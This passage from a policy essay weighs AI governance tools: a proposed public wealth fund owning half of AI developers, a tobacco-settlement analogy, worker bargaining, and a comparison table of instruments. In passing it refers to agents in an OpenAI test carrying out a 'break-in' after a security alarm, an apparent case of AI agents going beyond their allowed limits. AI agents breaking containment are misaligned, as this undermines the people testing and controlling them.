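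A fund of this kind could end the race in the two-developer example. Because it would own half of each developer, it would have the same reason as a single owner of both to make them careful, even if its commissioners cared only about money. That would change, as it would for the single owner, if speed made the whole prize much larger.

But the bill forbids the commissioners to use their votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates the companies' competitive conduct. They could ask OpenAI and Anthropic each to run more tests, but telling both to slow down together might break the law. Sanders presumably included this clause to keep prices competitive. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* doubts that the clause would work, because directors with the same goals would tend to vote the same way. The free-market think tank considers such coordination dangerous, while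 a safety campaigner would hope for it. A revised bill could allow the fund to coordinate only safety decisions.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted that the idea had supporters in the industry. The bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have suggested some kind of public fund, though neither had proposed giving up half its shares.

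### A state that lives on AI profits

A government that depends on AI profits has a reason not to slow AI down. Sanders estimates that the tax would put about $7 trillion into the fund, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'*. The bill allows the fund to pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 for every American. If a pause cut the fund's value by a fifth, the payment would fall by about $200 a person, and politicians who supported the pause would have to explain the loss. The bill also says that no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from dividends, which young AI companies rarely pay, so the public would soon have an interest in making those companies profitable.

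American states have been in this position with tobacco. In 1998 the large cigarette companies settled the states' lawsuits by promising them yearly payments. Five years later an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states. Many of the states' attorneys general still opposed smoking, but they asked for a smaller bond because their states' budgets now relied on the company's survival.

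Perticone made a related objection in June. He pointed out in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* that the moratorium on data centres would reduce the value of the companies that Sanders wanted the public to own. When he asked Sanders how the two bills fitted together, the senator "appeared a bit stumped". Two weeks later Sanders came closer to an answer. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement his office released with the bill, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". On this view, ownership is valuable mainly for the votes that come with the shares rather than for the income.

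That answers Perticone, because an owner may sensibly accept a lower return in exchange for safety. It doesn't answer the worry about tobacco, since a vote helps to slow AI only if those who hold it want to use it that way. The bill's protections for directors remove a legal obstacle but not this political one.

A partial remedy is to diversify the fund's investments, as Norway does. Its oil fund invests abroad in thousands of companies across many industries, so the government's income from it does not depend on how much oil Norway pumps that year. Sanders's fund would keep its shares in the AI companies. If it gradually exchanged the income-bearing part of its stake for a broad mix of investments and kept the votes, the yearly payments would depend less on AI. Congress could also fix the payments several years in advance, so that a pause would not immediately reduce them.

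### Bargaining over deployment

Workers can restrain companies without owning them. Under the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to and must tell them when material it gives them came from an AI. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal right to share in decisions about technology that can monitor employees, and since 2021 they have been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. American law is weaker. Employers must usually bargain about the effects of a major business decision, such as severance pay, but often not about the decision itself.

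Blackburn's proposal would require certain companies to report quarterly on layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs, which would give American unions some useful facts. A bill that gave workers a say before an employer introduced AI would go much further.

Bargaining of this kind directly limits corporate power over people who use AI at work or lose work to it. It does much less to prevent catastrophe, because it governs where an employer deploys a system, not how a developer trains it. A contract with a hospital or a film studio would not have affected the agents in OpenAI's test. Employees of the AI companies are better placed to reduce that risk, because they could bargain for the right to stop a test when a security alarm sounds, with no penalty if the alarm is false. An engineer with that right at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 might have prevented the break-in.

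The two aims can also conflict within a union. Electricians who build data centres want more of them, and the engineers most able to slow AI development often hold shares that will be worth more if it speeds up. The table compares all these instruments.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Corporate power | Catastrophic risk | Where the aims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | State law in California; federal discussion draft | Ends a company's control over what outsiders know | Can find dangers during training and internal use | A pass may shield a company from lawsuits |
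| Whistleblower protection | State law in California; federal bill | Protects employees against retaliation | Gives early warning | Little conflict, but California's law covers only catastrophes |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Ordinary liability is law; compulsory AI insurance is an idea | Makes companies pay for harm to strangers | Works for accidents that companies or insurers can pay for, not for extinction | Large firms get cover more easily, and a cap would subsidise them |
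| Data-centre moratorium | Federal bill; many local limits in force | Forces companies to accept conditions before they grow | Slows the supply of computing power | Makes existing data centres more valuable |
| Ban on superintelligence | Federal bill | Companies need a charter and can face dissolution | Strong if inspectors can detect violations and other countries join | A pause may protect today's leaders |
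| Licences and waiting periods | Idea for federal law | Limits the largest developers, but may keep out new ones | Gives people time to study each model | Exempting small firms helps competition but may miss dangerous models |
| Agreed slowdown with an antitrust exemption | Idea | May increase it, unless the exemption is narrow | Reduces pressure to race | A delay can protect profits |
| Public wealth fund | Federal bill | Takes half the shares and votes | Could favour caution, but may not coordinate rivals | The public comes to depend on AI profits |
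| Bargaining by workers | Law in Germany; union contracts in some American industries | Gives workers a say over how employers use AI | Small, except inside AI companies | Some workers gain from faster development |
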